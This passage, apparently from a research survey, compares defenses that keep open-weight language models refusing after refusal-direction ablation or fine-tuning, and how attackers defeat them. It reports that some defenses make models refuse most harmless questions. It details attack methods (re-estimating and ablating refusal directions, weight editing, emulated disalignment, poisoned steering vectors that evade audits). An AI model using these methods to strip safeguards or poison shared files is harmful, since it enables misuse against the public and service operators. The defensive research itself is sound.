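These comparisons come close to measuring how much disclosure adds to an attacker's success, but they give the informed attacker everything at once. They don't include an attacker who has only read about the method and builds a similar detector from the public weights. Building one for JBShield would take about 90 prompts. If prompts tested against the attacker's detector worked equally well on the host's, publishing the exact directions and thresholds would add little to publishing the method. The secret-key result suggests that such testing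 can fail when the attacker's detector uses a different direction. But that direction was random, while JBShield's directions come from how the public model represents harm and jailbreaks, so an attacker's version would probably be much closer to the host's.

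## Can refusal be trained so that no removable direction remains?

Unlike a hosted service, a developer who releases a model's weights can't keep part of the defense secret, so it has to work against attackers who know all of it. Several defenses train a model to keep refusing after an attacker has ablated the refusal direction. Another, INSEP, aims to keep the usual estimation method from finding such a direction. INSEP did well in its creators' tests on models with up to 14 billion parameters, but they did not test it against an attacker who searches for a new direction by other means. Brief fine-tuning also defeated it on the one small model where they tried this.

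### Training refusal to survive ablation

Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) ablates the refusal direction during training. The paper that introduced it, *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024), first compared ablation with four kinds of jailbreak prompt. On three models, all four shifted the activations roughly opposite to the refusal direction. When the researchers restored the refusal component, the jailbreaks mostly stopped working. This suggested that ablation could stand in for many attacks during training, with much less computation than searching for prompts.

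The training data pairs harmful requests with refusals. With probability p, the training program removes the refusal direction from the activations, so the model has to learn to refuse without it. The loss, averaged over the examples, is

L = −p·log P(refusal | ablated) − (1 − p)·log P(refusal | not ablated) − log P(helpful answer | harmless request)

The last term keeps the model useful. The refusal direction moves as the weights change, so the program recomputes it every four steps. After training, the model runs without ablation.

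ReFAT cut the success rate of ablation from 53.3% to 10.4% on Llama 3 8B, from 85.6% to 21.1% on Mistral 7B and from 92.8% to 18.8% on Gemma 7B. The defended Llama model already answered 7.6% of harmful requests without any attack, so ablation added only 2.8 percentage points. Training Llama on the same refusals without ablating the direction during training left the attack's success rate at 50.8%. Some GCG prompts still worked against ReFAT, often by making the model switch to another language or slang. Yu and colleagues suggest computing the direction from more varied instructions.

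DeepRefusal, by Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, removes the direction at random places during training:

h′ = h − QM·r(r·h)

Q and M are each randomly set to 0 or 1. Q determines whether to ablate at a given layer, and M determines whether to ablate at a given token in that layer. The model is also trained to switch to a refusal after a reply has begun with harmful text. Unlike ReFAT, DeepRefusal uses one direction computed in advance, because recomputing it during training gave unstable results. Xie and colleagues report that the method cut attack success by about 95% across four model families and six attacks.

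Publishing that precomputed direction would probably help an attacker very little, since the model has learned to refuse without it. The attacker would do better to estimate a new direction from the finished model. Brugere and colleagues raise this objection to the whole approach. Because the training leaves harmful and harmless activations far apart, an attacker who uses other prompts, another layer or another token position can still find a direction that works. They also discuss extended refusals, a method that spreads refusal over more token positions. Its developers tested it on three models, but only against ordinary ablation.

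*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) presents abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which simulates an attack on the weights during training. At each step, the training program makes an ablated copy of the model, choosing the edit that makes harmful answers most likely. It then computes a change to the copy's weights that would make those answers less likely, and applies that change to the original. On Gemma 3 1B, ART lowered the success rate of ablation from 93% to 49%, but the share of harmless instructions that the model refused rose from 0% to 11%.

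### What happened when other researchers attacked these defenses

Muhamed and colleagues put ReFAT through the same three tests as circuit breakers. They also tested RepBend, which reshapes a model's activations during training. These are the attack success rates on Llama 3 8B:

| Test | Undefended | RepBend | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | 85.1% | 4.8% | 4.4% |
| Automated weight editing | 88.7% | 1.3% | 85.3% |
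| Repeated re-estimation | 73% | 58% | 60% |

As in the circuit-breaker tests, the last row relies on a single judge.

ReFAT stopped the attack it was trained on. But the automated editor worked nearly as well against ReFAT as it did on the undefended model, and its user doesn't need to know that the model was trained with ReFAT. RepBend resisted the editor far better, possibly because its training spread refusal over many weights. Neither defense held up well against an attacker who kept re-estimating the refusal direction.

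Repeated re-estimation damaged the ReFAT model more than the RepBend model. After eight rounds, ReFAT scored 4.01 on a ten-point conversation test and RepBend scored 6.17. Some of the answers counted as successful attacks on ReFAT may therefore be of little use to an attacker.

Latent adversarial training (LAT) trains a model against changes to the residual stream that make harmful answers more likely. The trained model gave harmful answers 6.8% of the time under single ablation and 82.3% of the time under automated editing. It also answered only 20.8% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, compared with 94.8% for the undefended model, 60.4% for ReFAT and 98.4% for RepBend. A model that refuses this often will look safe on many tests of harm.

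Results varied widely on other models. RepBend allowed 81.0% under single ablation on Mistral 7B, slightly less than the 86.3% on the undefended model. ReFAT allowed 57.6% on Mistral 7B but only 8.4% on Qwen3 8B. As with circuit breakers, better tuning might help.

Muhamed and colleagues also disagree with Yu and colleagues, who developed ReFAT and found that it cut GCG's success rate on Llama 3 8B from 27.1% to 13.3%. Muhamed and colleagues measured 27.7% without ReFAT and 30.6% with it. Both teams averaged scores from the same three judges, so the choice of judge probably doesn't explain the difference.

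### Removing the signal that attackers estimate

Brugere and colleagues developed INSEP, a defense that targets the attacker's estimate of the refusal direction. It fine-tunes the model until the activations of harmful and harmless prompts overlap along that direction.

The training program first projects each activation h onto the estimated refusal direction r, which gives the number r·h. It then computes

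separability = (m₁ − m₂)² / (v₁ + v₂)

where m₁ and v₁ are the mean and variance of r·h over harmful prompts, and m₂ and v₂ are the same for harmless prompts. Suppose the means are 7 and 2 and the variances are 2 and 3. The separability is 5² / 5 = 5. If training brings the means to 3 and 2.5 without changing the variances, it falls to 0.5² / 5 = 0.05.

The model can't lower this ratio just by shrinking its activations, because halving every activation divides both the squared difference and the variances by four. The program also re-estimates r at every step, as an attacker would after downloading the finished model.

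Harmful and harmless prompts can overlap on average while some remain easy to tell apart, so at each step INSEP draws 128 of each and picks the 64 from each group that are most separable along a chosen axis. There are about 10³⁷ ways to choose 64 prompts from 128, but once each group is sorted by position on the axis, the best choice is always 64 consecutive prompts. Each group has 65 such runs, so INSEP only has to compare 65 × 65 = 4,225 pairs of runs.

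Reducing separability alone could destroy the model's ability to tell which requests to refuse. INSEP therefore adds three losses that preserve its behavior:

L = a·(separability / starting separability) + b·R + c·C + d·P

R is low when the model refuses harmful requests as the original model did, and C is low when it answers harmless requests as the original did. P is low when the model refuses even after an attacker has written the start of its answer. The constants a to d weight the terms.

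Removing C from training lowered harm on Qwen2.5 7B under all five attacks, but it left only 59% of responses coherent. The apparent improvement therefore came from damaging the model.

Brugere and colleagues compared pairs of harmful and harmless prompts on Llama 3.2 1B. Before training, the harmful prompt scored higher along the estimated refusal direction in 99.7% of pairs. After training, it scored higher in 48.8%, close to the 50% expected by chance, but another direction still separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly.

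Brugere and colleagues then ablated that other direction. Harm, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.036 on the defended model, about the same as the 0.032 from ordinary ablation. On the undefended model, the same two attacks produced 0.395 and 0.540, respectively. The researchers think the remaining direction reflects what a prompt is about, not the decision to refuse. A model can therefore still represent harmful and harmless prompts in clearly different ways without giving attackers a direction they can ablate to remove refusal.

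### The benchmark, and why low harm can mislead

The benchmark that Brugere and colleagues used for circuit breakers compares seven defenses, including INSEP, on eight models under five attacks. They trained each defense three times and repeated three of the attacks with different samples of prompts. The table gives the composite score for low harm, usable answers and retained knowledge. The last column uses only the most harmful attack on each model instead of the average of all five.

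| Defense | Average over five attacks | Most harmful attack only |
|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.799 | 0.741 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.563 | 0.323 |
| ART | 0.556 | 0.403 |
| LAT | 0.517 | 0.215 |
| Booster | 0.474 | 0.225 |
| Undefended | 0.469 | 0.170 |
| ReFAT | 0.391 | 0.230 |
| AMRA (seven models) | 0.378 | 0.326 |

Booster is designed to resist fine-tuning, while AMRA gives attackers a false signal. INSEP's lead is larger in the last column, the one that matters more for open-weight models. The automated editor was the strongest attack on every undefended model. It produced average harm of 0.820 without a defense and 0.081 with INSEP.

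The harm scores alone would have given a different ranking. On Llama 3.2 1B, LAT had a harm score of only 0.003, but it refused more than 86% of harmless prompts. On Gemma 2 2B, AMRA scored 0.007, but only 17% of its responses tried to answer the question. Asked how to make a realistic prank document, an AMRA model produced a repetitive, meaningless heading. A harm classifier scores all of these responses well because none of them helps with anything harmful.

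ART had a milder version of this problem. Given 500 harmful prompts, its version of Llama 3.2 1B replied to 163 with evasions, such as saying that it didn't understand the request. The researchers followed up on all 163 to see whether the next turn would produce harmful answers. None did, and 159 of the new replies repeated the evasion word for word. The evasions worked as refusals, but the model also gave them to harmless questions.

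The low scores for ReFAT warrant some caution because Brugere and colleagues found no public code for ReFAT, ART or AMRA and wrote their own versions from the papers. The tuning that helped circuit breakers on Qwen2.5 7B also raised ART's composite score from 0.607 to 0.730, but raised ReFAT's only to 0.398, still below the undefended model's. The team that made INSEP also designed the benchmark and chose the score, and nobody outside the team has repeated the comparison.

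### What an attacker could still try against INSEP

Brugere and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test an attacker who re-optimizes the direction on the defended model. Wollschläger and colleagues' gradient search is one way to do this, and it works even if the average activations don't differ. If refusal in an INSEP model still depends on a few directions, this search might find them.

The INSEP paper might save an attacker some time, because it explains why averaging fails and names a kind of attack it left out. But the search method was already public, and an attacker who saw ordinary ablation fail could try it without knowing about INSEP.

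Some of the tested attacks also exposed weaknesses in INSEP. An attack that removes several local directions was the most harmful on average, scoring 0.113, compared with 0.418 on the undefended models. INSEP was weakest on Mistral 7B, where harm under the five attacks ranged from 0.231 to 0.373.

Searching over token positions also helped attackers. On Llama 3.2 1B, it raised worst-case harm to 0.328, still well below the undefended model's 0.795. Training INSEP on five positions instead of one reduced worst-case harm to 0.133 but took more than three times as many steps.

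The attackers in the benchmark mostly drew their prompts from the same public collections as INSEP's training data, which could have favored the defense. On Llama 3.2 1B, the researchers also estimated the refusal direction from a separate collection. Harm was 0.033 with INSEP and 0.489 without it, so the protection did not depend on the attacker using prompts from the same collections as the training data.

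Like a circuit breaker, INSEP is a low-rank adapter, so it offers no protection if attackers can download the original model.

### Fine-tuning and ablation defeat different defenses

Training against ablation does little to stop an attacker who fine-tunes the model. INSEP did no better than circuit breakers in the fine-tuning test on Llama 3.2 1B, and its harm score of 0.717 was close to the undefended model's. ART also made almost no difference on Llama 3.1 8B, where Kuo and colleagues found that fine-tuning succeeded 76.8% of the time with the defense and 76.6% without it.

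Defenses against fine-tuning have the opposite weakness. Kuo and colleagues tested two of them, TAR and SEAM. TAR simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and teaches the model to keep refusing afterward. SEAM trains the model so that fine-tuning it toward harmful answers also damages its ordinary abilities. Neither prevents an attacker from using knowledge the model already has. The table gives attack success rates on Llama 3.1 8B for three collections of harmful requests.

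| Requests | SEAM, no attack | SEAM, ablation | TAR, no attack | TAR, ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 2% | 73% | 5% | 26% |
| AdvBench | 0% | 96% | 4% | 62% |
| HarmBench | 1% | 93% | 29% | 33% |

These rates count a request as answered if any of 96 edited copies of the model answers it, which overstates how well a single edit works. With one copy, chosen in advance on other prompts, the attack on SEAM succeeded 58% of the time on BeaverTails, 84% on AdvBench and 8% on HarmBench. With five copies, the HarmBench rate rose to 90%, so an attacker needs only a few tries.

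TAR's better results are less reliable. A second table in the same paper gives 68% instead of 62% for AdvBench, and 77% instead of 33% for HarmBench. TAR also reduced the model's MMLU score from 68.0 to 47.4 before any attack, so some of its resistance came with a large loss of ability.

Combining defenses helped somewhat. In a separate experiment on BeaverTails, fine-tuning attacks succeeded 43.0% of the time and ablation 67.0% of the time against TAR and ART together, compared with 76.6% and 99.0% against the undefended model. Ablation succeeded 83.0% of the time against TAR alone, much more than the 26% in the earlier experiment, so TAR's protection seems to depend heavily on the setup.

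Defenses built to resist harmful fine-tuning may only delay its effects. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested six of them on four models by continuing the same attack for longer. They fine-tuned each model for three passes over 9,000 harmful examples at each of three learning rates, which gave 72 runs on defended models. Every one of these runs left the model more harmful than at release, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. At the highest learning rate, all six defended versions of Llama 3.1 8B ended with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model.

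Zloczower and colleagues argue that each of these defenses protects only against the kind of attack its developer assumed, such as a short simulated attack or a small change to the weights. The developer has to make that assumption before release, and the attacker decides afterward how long to train. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tries to address this by simulating longer attacks during training and reports better robustness, but an attacker can still train for longer than the simulation did.

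Some of the defenses made the attack less useful. VAA kept harm on Zephyr 7B at or below 0.069 throughout, but the defended model's accuracy on general questions was already down to 42.5% at release, compared with 66.4% for the undefended model. In other runs, the model became more harmful but less capable. Llama 2 7B did not lose capability this way when defended with Vaccine, which trains refusals while disturbing the activations. At the highest learning rate, its harm rose from 0.013 to 0.393 and its accuracy rose from 45.1% to 53.7%.

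The attack used no information about the defenses in any of the 72 runs. Zloczower and colleagues deliberately varied only the training time and learning rate, so their results show what an uninformed attacker can do by adjusting those two settings. An attacker who knew which defense a model had might choose better data or a better objective and finish sooner, but the study did not test how much time this would save.

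## Can a defense that misleads the attacker survive being published?

A defense that misleads attackers can remain partly effective after they learn how it works, but it is useless if they can download the original, undefended model. Decoy Direction Optimization (DDO) and AMRA hide where the model represents refusal, so that ablation removes the wrong thing. Fool's Gold instead lets the attacker remove refusal, but the altered model then gives unreliable answers to hazardous requests.

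### How DDO corrupts the attacker's estimate

Muhamed and colleagues, who also ran the three tests on circuit breakers, developed a defense called DDO. It leaves the model's refusal mechanism in place and adds a second, much larger signal that appears mainly on harmful prompts. An attacker who compares average activations on harmful and harmless prompts then finds mostly the added signal.

The signal comes from a few neurons, which are small units within a layer that read the residual stream and write a vector back to it. DDO edits neurons that normally contribute little. Each edited neuron measures how far its input x extends along the refusal direction, a = r·x, and writes

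decoy = s·β·a²·g(βa)·u

Here u is a direction perpendicular to r, and the constants s and β control the strength. The function g rises from 0 for very negative inputs to 1 for large positive ones. When a is large and positive, doubling it roughly quadruples the decoy, but the neuron writes very little when a is negative.

The shape of the curve matters. Muhamed and colleagues also tried a decoy that grew in proportion to a, and an attacker who re-estimated the direction on the defended model succeeded 92% of the time.

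The choice of u also matters, since ablation still succeeded 72.3% of the time with random perpendicular directions. DDO therefore adjusts u by simulating the attack during training. It estimates a refusal direction on the defended model, ablates it, and changes the decoys so that the ablated model behaves more like the defended one. Other parts of the training preserve refusals and harmless answers. One part makes refusals begin with words of refusal, because the model could otherwise open with "Sure" and then refuse mid-sentence. Without that part, the attack succeeded 41.8% of the time.

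All the other weights stay frozen. A training run uses 256 prompts and takes about two minutes on one GPU.

### The overlap bound

Muhamed and colleagues prove a limit on how closely the attacker's estimate can line up with refusal. For an attacker who removes one direction, it is

overlap ≤ q / (D − ρ)

The overlap is 0 if the attacker's direction is perpendicular to refusal and 1 if the two are the same. In the difference that the attacker measures between harmful and harmless prompts, D is the length of the decoy part, ρ is the length of everything else, and q is the length of the refusal part within that remainder. The bound holds if the decoy is perpendicular to refusal and D is larger than ρ. It means that a decoy much stronger than the rest of the difference pulls the attacker's estimate away from refusal.

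Suppose activations have three dimensions: refusal, the decoy, and something unrelated such as the topic. Without a defense, the attacker measures a difference of (4, 0, 3), which has length 5. Its overlap with refusal is 4/5 = 0.8.

DDO adds a decoy of 40, so the attacker now measures (4, 40, 3), which has length 40.3. The overlap falls to 4/40.3, or about 0.10. The bound gives 4/(40 − 5) = 0.11, slightly above the true value. With a decoy of only 8, the bound would be 4/(8 − 5) = 1.33, which is uninformative because an overlap can't exceed 1.

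If a layer writes a refusal signal of (4, 0, 0), ablating the attacker's first direction reduces the signal's refusal component from 4 to 1.44, while ablating the second reduces it only to 3.96.

But a small overlap doesn't guarantee that refusal survives. The measured difference (4, 40, 3) lies entirely along the attacker's direction, so ablation erases all of it, including the 4 units of refusal. For DDO to work, some of the refusal signal has to arrive without the decoy. This could happen if ablation erases the decoy early and later layers then write more refusal. That would fit Muhamed and colleagues' results on Qwen3, where ablation succeeded 35% of the time when the decoys came before the layers responsible for refusal and 80% when they were among those layers.

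An attacker can also remove several directions at once. If they remove k, D in the bound becomes the strength of the k-th strongest decoy, so the defender needs k strong decoys. With a fixed total budget B, the defender does best by giving each of k decoys a strength of B/√k. In the example, splitting a budget of 40 across four decoys gives each a strength of 20, and the bound rises from 0.11 to 4/(20 − 5) = 0.27.

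The same trade-off appeared on Llama-3-8B. Increasing the number of decoy groups from one to four raised the success rate of single-direction ablation from 10% to 27%, but lowered the success rate of the largest multi-direction attack in that experiment from 5% to 2%.

### How well DDO worked

| Test on Llama-3-8B | Undefended | DDO |
|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | 85.1% | 1.8% |
| Automated weight editing | 88.7% | 18.0% |
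| Repeated re-estimation | 73% | 65% |

The first two rows use a version with one decoy per edited layer and average the verdicts of three judges. The last row uses a version with eight groups of decoys and a single judge. The bound gives no guarantee for that test, because the difference the attacker measures changes after every round. Another eight-group version, with separately tuned settings, reached 75%, slightly worse than no defense.

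DDO did make the attack slower and more damaging to the model's conversation ability. The undefended model reached its peak in the first round, and its score on a ten-point conversation test fell only from 7.89 to 7.47. The DDO model in the table reached its peak in the fifth round, after about ten minutes, with a score of 6.17. The separately tuned version reached 75% only in the eighth round, when its score had fallen to 2.95 and many of its answers were probably useless.

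On five other model families, single ablation succeeded between 0% and 8% of the time. On Llama-3-8B, success stayed between 6% and 12%, with no trend, as the number of the attacker's prompts in each group rose from 32 to 1,024. More prompts reduce random error, but the decoy changes the average that the attacker is trying to measure.

The defense had little effect on ordinary use. Llama's MMLU score fell from 68.1 to 66.8, and the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding questions it answered fell from 94.8% to 91.6%.

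These results all come from DDO's makers. Brugere and colleagues had finished their benchmark when DDO appeared in September 2026, so they didn't test it. They describe newer attacks that choose directions without relying on the difference between two averages, the quantity DDO was trained to corrupt. Muhamed and colleagues leave for future work any tests against other ways of estimating the direction.

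### Attempts to undo DDO

Muhamed and colleagues tested three ways an attacker who knows that a model has DDO might try to undo it. In each, the attacker ranks neurons by how much they look like decoys, switches off the top candidates and then ablates the refusal direction as usual. Success ranged from 4% to 17%, compared with 80% on the undefended model. Switching off all the edited neurons should leave a nearly ordinary model, so these low rates suggest that the searches missed most of them.

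One of the searches looks for neurons that respond to the refusal direction, but Muhamed and colleagues explain that the attacker's estimate of that direction is already corrupted. On three other models, the edited neurons mostly blended in with natural ones when ranked this way, although in one layer of Yi the edited neuron stood out clearly.

A general attack that removed several directions at once did far better, without using any knowledge of DDO. Its success rate rose from 4% with one direction to 79% with the largest number tested, almost the same as on the undefended model. This test didn't measure how usable the model remained. The figures also vary a lot between versions of DDO. One attack succeeded 39% of the time in this test but only 5% of the time in the trade-off experiment above.

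So in these tests, knowing about DDO helped an attacker much less than removing more directions did. The informed attacks were fairly simple, though. Muhamed and colleagues point out that the edited neurons have an unusual numerical pattern that a detector could flag. A maker could disguise the pattern, but none of the tested models had this disguise. A well-designed search based on the published details might therefore do better than the three they tried.

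### AMRA's refusal aliases

Unlike DDO, which drowns out the refusal signal, AMRA replaces it with a small random vector, or alias (Truong, 2026, *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*). It edits the weights that write refusal to the residual stream so that they write the alias instead, then patches the weights that read from the stream so that they respond to the alias as they once did to refusal.

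For one refusal direction v of length 1 and an alias a, the edit changes a layer's output y to

y′ = y + (a − v)(v·y)

Suppose y = (3, 2), v = (1, 0) and a = (0, 0.1). Then v·y = 3, and y′ = (3, 2) + 3 × (−1, 0.1) = (0, 2.3). The refusal component of 3 has become a change of 0.3 in the other coordinate, where ordinary variation between prompts can hide it.

Truong measured the effect with a refusal score, which is higher when the model is more inclined to refuse.

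| Model | Score before ablation, undefended | Score after ablation, undefended | Score after ablation, AMRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 10.0 | 5.7 | 7.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.1 | −16.0 | −1.3 |

On Llama, AMRA recovered about half of what ablation removed. On Gemma it recovered more, but the score stayed negative, and the share of math word problems the model solved fell from 56.2% to 33.6%. Truong attributes this loss to the larger edit his search chose for Gemma.

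He tested only one attack and acknowledges that an attacker who searches repeatedly or uses nonlinear methods might get around the aliases. Knowing the method could help such an attacker, because the patched weights contain everything needed to translate the aliases back into refusals.

AMRA looks less reliable in Brugere and colleagues' results than in Truong's own tests. On Qwen2.5-7B, their version of AMRA kept harm below 0.07 under all four attacks that edit weights, but only 54% of its responses were coherent. Its overall score also varied much more between training runs than any other defense's. Truong might get better results on the same model with other settings.

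### Fool's Gold trains the altered model to be wrong

Someone who ablates a model defended with DDO or AMRA can usually tell that the attack failed, because the model still refuses. *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026), a Microsoft paper published in August, describes a defense that makes the attack appear to succeed. It trains the model to refuse hazardous requests normally, but to give confident, wrong answers once someone has removed its refusals. Russinovich compares this to honeypots, the fake systems and documents that security teams leave for intruders to find.

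The training starts from wrong answers that look right. Russinovich removes refusal from the original model, collects its answers to chemical and biological requests, and has the model rewrite each one with a critical detail falsified. He then trains the defended model to minimize

L = −log P(wrong answer | harmful request, ablated) − log P(refusal | harmful request, not ablated) + 2·K

where K measures how far the model's predictions on harmless text have moved from the original's. ReFAT also ablates refusal during training, but it teaches the ablated model to refuse, while Fool's Gold teaches it to answer wrongly.

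In a second stage, the program samples answers from the ablated model and a judge checks them for errors. The training then makes flawed answers more likely than usable ones.

An experiment by Russinovich shows that training can tie a behavior to the attack in this way. He trained Qwen3-14B to begin its answers with a meaningless marker while simulating an ablation attack. On new prompts, the average probability of the marker was 0.5% before a real attack and almost 100% after it. When he trained the marker without the simulated attack, the probability was 78% before a real attack and 0.1% after it.

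Russinovich tested the full method on eight models, using hazardous requests that were not in the training data. He made a new attack on each defended model and confirmed that the attack removed refusal before checking the answers' accuracy. GPT-4.1 then judged whether each answer had a fatal flaw, meaning an error that would make the procedure fail.

| Model | Fatal flaws after attack, undefended | Fatal flaws after attack, Fool's Gold |
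|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 18.6% | 89.9% |
| gemma-4-31B | 1.8% | 85.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 45.2% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 6.9% | 65.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 6.4% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9.8% | 51.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 13.0% | 50.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 13.6% | 20.2% |

Seven of the eight models passed the test. Between 51% and 90% of their answers had fatal flaws, an increase of 27 to 84 percentage points over the undefended models. The eighth, Qwen3.5-9B, fell short of the 40% minimum Russinovich had set in advance. The result for gpt-oss-20b overstates the defense's effect, since nearly half of the undefended model's answers were already wrong.

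The true gains are probably smaller. An expert checked a sample of the answers without knowing GPT-4.1's verdicts. Among the answers the expert could classify, he or she found fatal flaws in 85.7% of those GPT-4.1 had marked as fatally flawed and in 40.4% of those it had passed. If those rates apply equally to both versions of a model, every 100 extra flaws that GPT-4.1 counts correspond to only 85.7 − 40.4 = 45.3 real ones, and the 71-point gain on Qwen3-14B would shrink to about 32 points.

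Russinovich notes that a classifier that checks only whether the model complied would score the attack on a defended model as almost 100% successful. Fool's Gold therefore can't be compared with DDO or circuit breakers using an ordinary attack success rate.

### What an informed attacker can do about the false answers

An attacker who knows that a model has this defense still can't tell which answers are wrong. Publishing the defense might even help the defender, because an attacker who expects half the answers to fail has less reason to act on any of them. Russinovich's argument relies on this effect. In the subjects he tested, acting on an answer takes time and money, so answers that are often wrong are much less useful to an attacker who can't tell which ones are right.

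He also tried to remove the false answers as an informed attacker might. He looked for a direction whose ablation would restore correct answers, even using the judge's verdicts to guide the search, but found none. Across five variants of the attack on Qwen3-14B, between 91% and 96% of answers still had fatal flaws. Retraining the model with rewards for compliance still left more than half of the answers fatally flawed. The reward favored answers that looked helpful, including the false ones.

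Other results were much worse for the defense. In a test of how much a persistent attacker could recover, 2 of 24 prompts (8.3%) yielded a fully usable answer on Qwen3-14B, 6 of 24 (25%) on gemma-4-31B, and 15 of 24 (62.5%) on Qwen3.5-27B. These percentages are imprecise with only 24 prompts per model, but the gap between the two Qwen models is large. Both Qwen models had passed the main test, so a high rate of flawed answers is not enough to show that an attacker can't get correct ones.

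Attackers with another source of information can also weaken the defense. In one test on Qwen3-14B, using such a source cut the share of fatally flawed answers from 83.4% to 29.5%. Russinovich's main claim covers only attackers without an independent source of correct answers.

The false answers are also meant to appear only after someone alters the model. When jailbreak prompts got past refusal on the defended but unaltered Qwen3-14B, 18.6% of answers had fatal flaws, about the same as the 20.0% on the original model. An attacker who has read about the defense therefore has a reason to leave the weights alone and rely on prompts. The weights file doesn't show this directly, though an attacker could also discover it by trying both approaches and checking the answers.

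### The risk to people who use modified copies

People who download a modified model often did not modify it themselves. Someone might choose a copy without refusals to write fiction or do security research, without knowing that its maker started from a defended model. Russinovich warns that such users could receive false answers stated confidently.

His tests on harmless laboratory questions suggest that this could happen outside hazardous subjects. After the attack, defended models answered correctly 2.9 percentage points less often on average than undefended ones. The loss was largest on gpt-oss-20b, at 9.8 points. Even before any attack, the defended version of that model gave specific wrong answers about 5 points more often than the original, so people who use the official release could be affected too.

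A wrong answer to a hazardous request can still be unsafe, because an error that makes a procedure fail can also make it more dangerous to the person who tries it or to people nearby. In an audit of 448 answers, 6.9% of those from defended models were potentially more hazardous because of their errors, compared with 1.3% of the flawed answers from undefended models. Russinovich says he has not shown how to make the errors reliably safe, and that doing so would need stronger supervision than his study used.

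He recommends that any release carry a notice that altered copies may give false answers, and a signal of where the model came from. That would help people who read the official page. But anyone who uploads an altered copy can leave the notice out, and the people who download that copy are the users most at risk.

### Why the undefended original has to stay secret

DDO, AMRA and Fool's Gold all stop protecting a model if the original model is public, because an attacker can use that instead. Muhamed and colleagues account for this by assuming that the attacker knows the method but doesn't have the original. Truong writes that access to the original defeats the purpose of AMRA, and Russinovich says that Fool's Gold offers no protection if the original is public.

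All three tested their defenses on models whose originals are public, such as Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-14B, so the defended versions would not protect those models. The assumption can hold only for a model's first release.

Truong and Russinovich both describe their methods as tools for a first release. Muhamed and colleagues go further and argue that DDO is fast enough for hosting platforms and other distributors to apply to every model they pass on, including versions that users have fine-tuned or merged. In most of these cases, someone else already has the original and may have published it elsewhere. A platform that hosted only hardened copies would make unrefusing models slightly less convenient to get, but it wouldn't stop an attacker who looked for the original on another site.

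The original only partly meets Kerckhoffs's standard for a secret. It is the only thing the developer has to protect, but the developer can't replace it after a leak, whereas a hosted service can replace a detector's key.

A published model related to the original could also help an attacker. *Emulated Disalignment* (Zhou et al., 2024) pairs a safety-trained chat model with the pre-trained model it came from. The method compares the two models' predictions for each token, which shows what safety training changed, and pushes the output in the opposite direction. It requires no further training, and it roughly doubled the harmfulness of the pre-trained models' responses.

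Developers often publish a pre-trained version of a model alongside the chat version. Even if they kept the undefended chat model secret, the pre-trained version would give attackers half of such a pair. It would also contain much of the same knowledge without the false answers that Fool's Gold adds. The tests of DDO, AMRA and Fool's Gold didn't include an attacker with a related model like this, so it is unclear how much protection would remain.

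An exact original would reveal even more about DDO. DDO edits only a few neurons, so subtracting one set of weights from the other would show exactly which ones. The edited neurons would be harder to find using a pre-trained relative, because chat training changes weights throughout the model.

Keeping the original secret also matters less if another developer has already published an equally capable model without such a defense, because attackers can use that one instead. Russinovich therefore proposes Fool's Gold for new models or new levels of capability, where the first public copy could be the defended one.

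## Can a shared steering file harm the people who load it?

A steering file can work as described and still weaken a model's refusals, either by accident or because someone tampered with the data used to make it. The risk falls on people who load a file that someone else made, such as a company that adds one to a customer chatbot. Attackers don't need a tampered file to remove refusals from a model they run themselves, because ablation does so more reliably, but they could use one to weaken a service that someone else runs.

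People already share steering files. In *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface*, Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) note that llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on home computers, has built-in support for them. Hugging Face hosts vectors for models such as Llama 3 and Mistral Large, though it hosts far fewer vectors than models.

### A poisoned vector that passes its checks

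Aidakhmetov and colleagues tested a scenario in which a stranger publishes example texts, the steering vector computed from them, a recommended strength and a certificate that the vector matches the texts. A careful user then recomputes the vector, reads the texts and tries the vector on harmless prompts.

The researchers built eight vectors, four each for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, to make the model answer in Spanish, in French, in lowercase letters or in bold. They made each vector from 20 pairs of texts, where one text in each pair asked for the feature and the other didn't. Changing 4% to 6% of the tokens in these texts was enough to make the vector point partly against refusal, and most of the changes read like ordinary rewording.

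Three language models judged the answers to 100 harmful requests by majority vote. The attack success rate was 20% to 55% with the poisoned vectors, 19 to 51 percentage points higher than with clean vectors at the same strength. The gap was largest for the lowercase vector on Llama, where the rate was 55% with the poisoned vector and 4% with the clean one.

Poisoning the vectors hardly changed their advertised effect. In six combinations, the share of harmless prompts that produced the promised feature stayed within 7 percentage points of the clean vector's. In the other two, it rose by 8 and 11 points, so a user who tried the poisoned vector might have preferred it to the clean one. Only the lowercase vector on Gemma would have looked suspicious, because even the clean version worked just 14% of the time.

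The certificate didn't help because it proves only that someone computed the vector correctly from the published texts. Here the harm comes from the texts, so a user who repeats the calculation gets the same poisoned vector.

Reading the texts didn't help much either. Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as a safety auditor, flagged all 128 openly harmful prompts used to calibrate it and none of the 320 clean texts, but only 17 of the 960 poisoned ones. Most of the poisoned texts look harmless individually, and the shift against refusal appears only when the model's activations are averaged. An attacker could also run the same audit before publishing and replace any texts it flags.

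Cruder damage to the data matters less. In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) replaced or mislabeled whole examples and found that steering mostly still worked when 10% to 20% of the examples were corrupted. But when the replacements all came from another trait, such as power-seeking, the vector could start to encourage that trait too, and a user might not notice because the vector still had its main effect.

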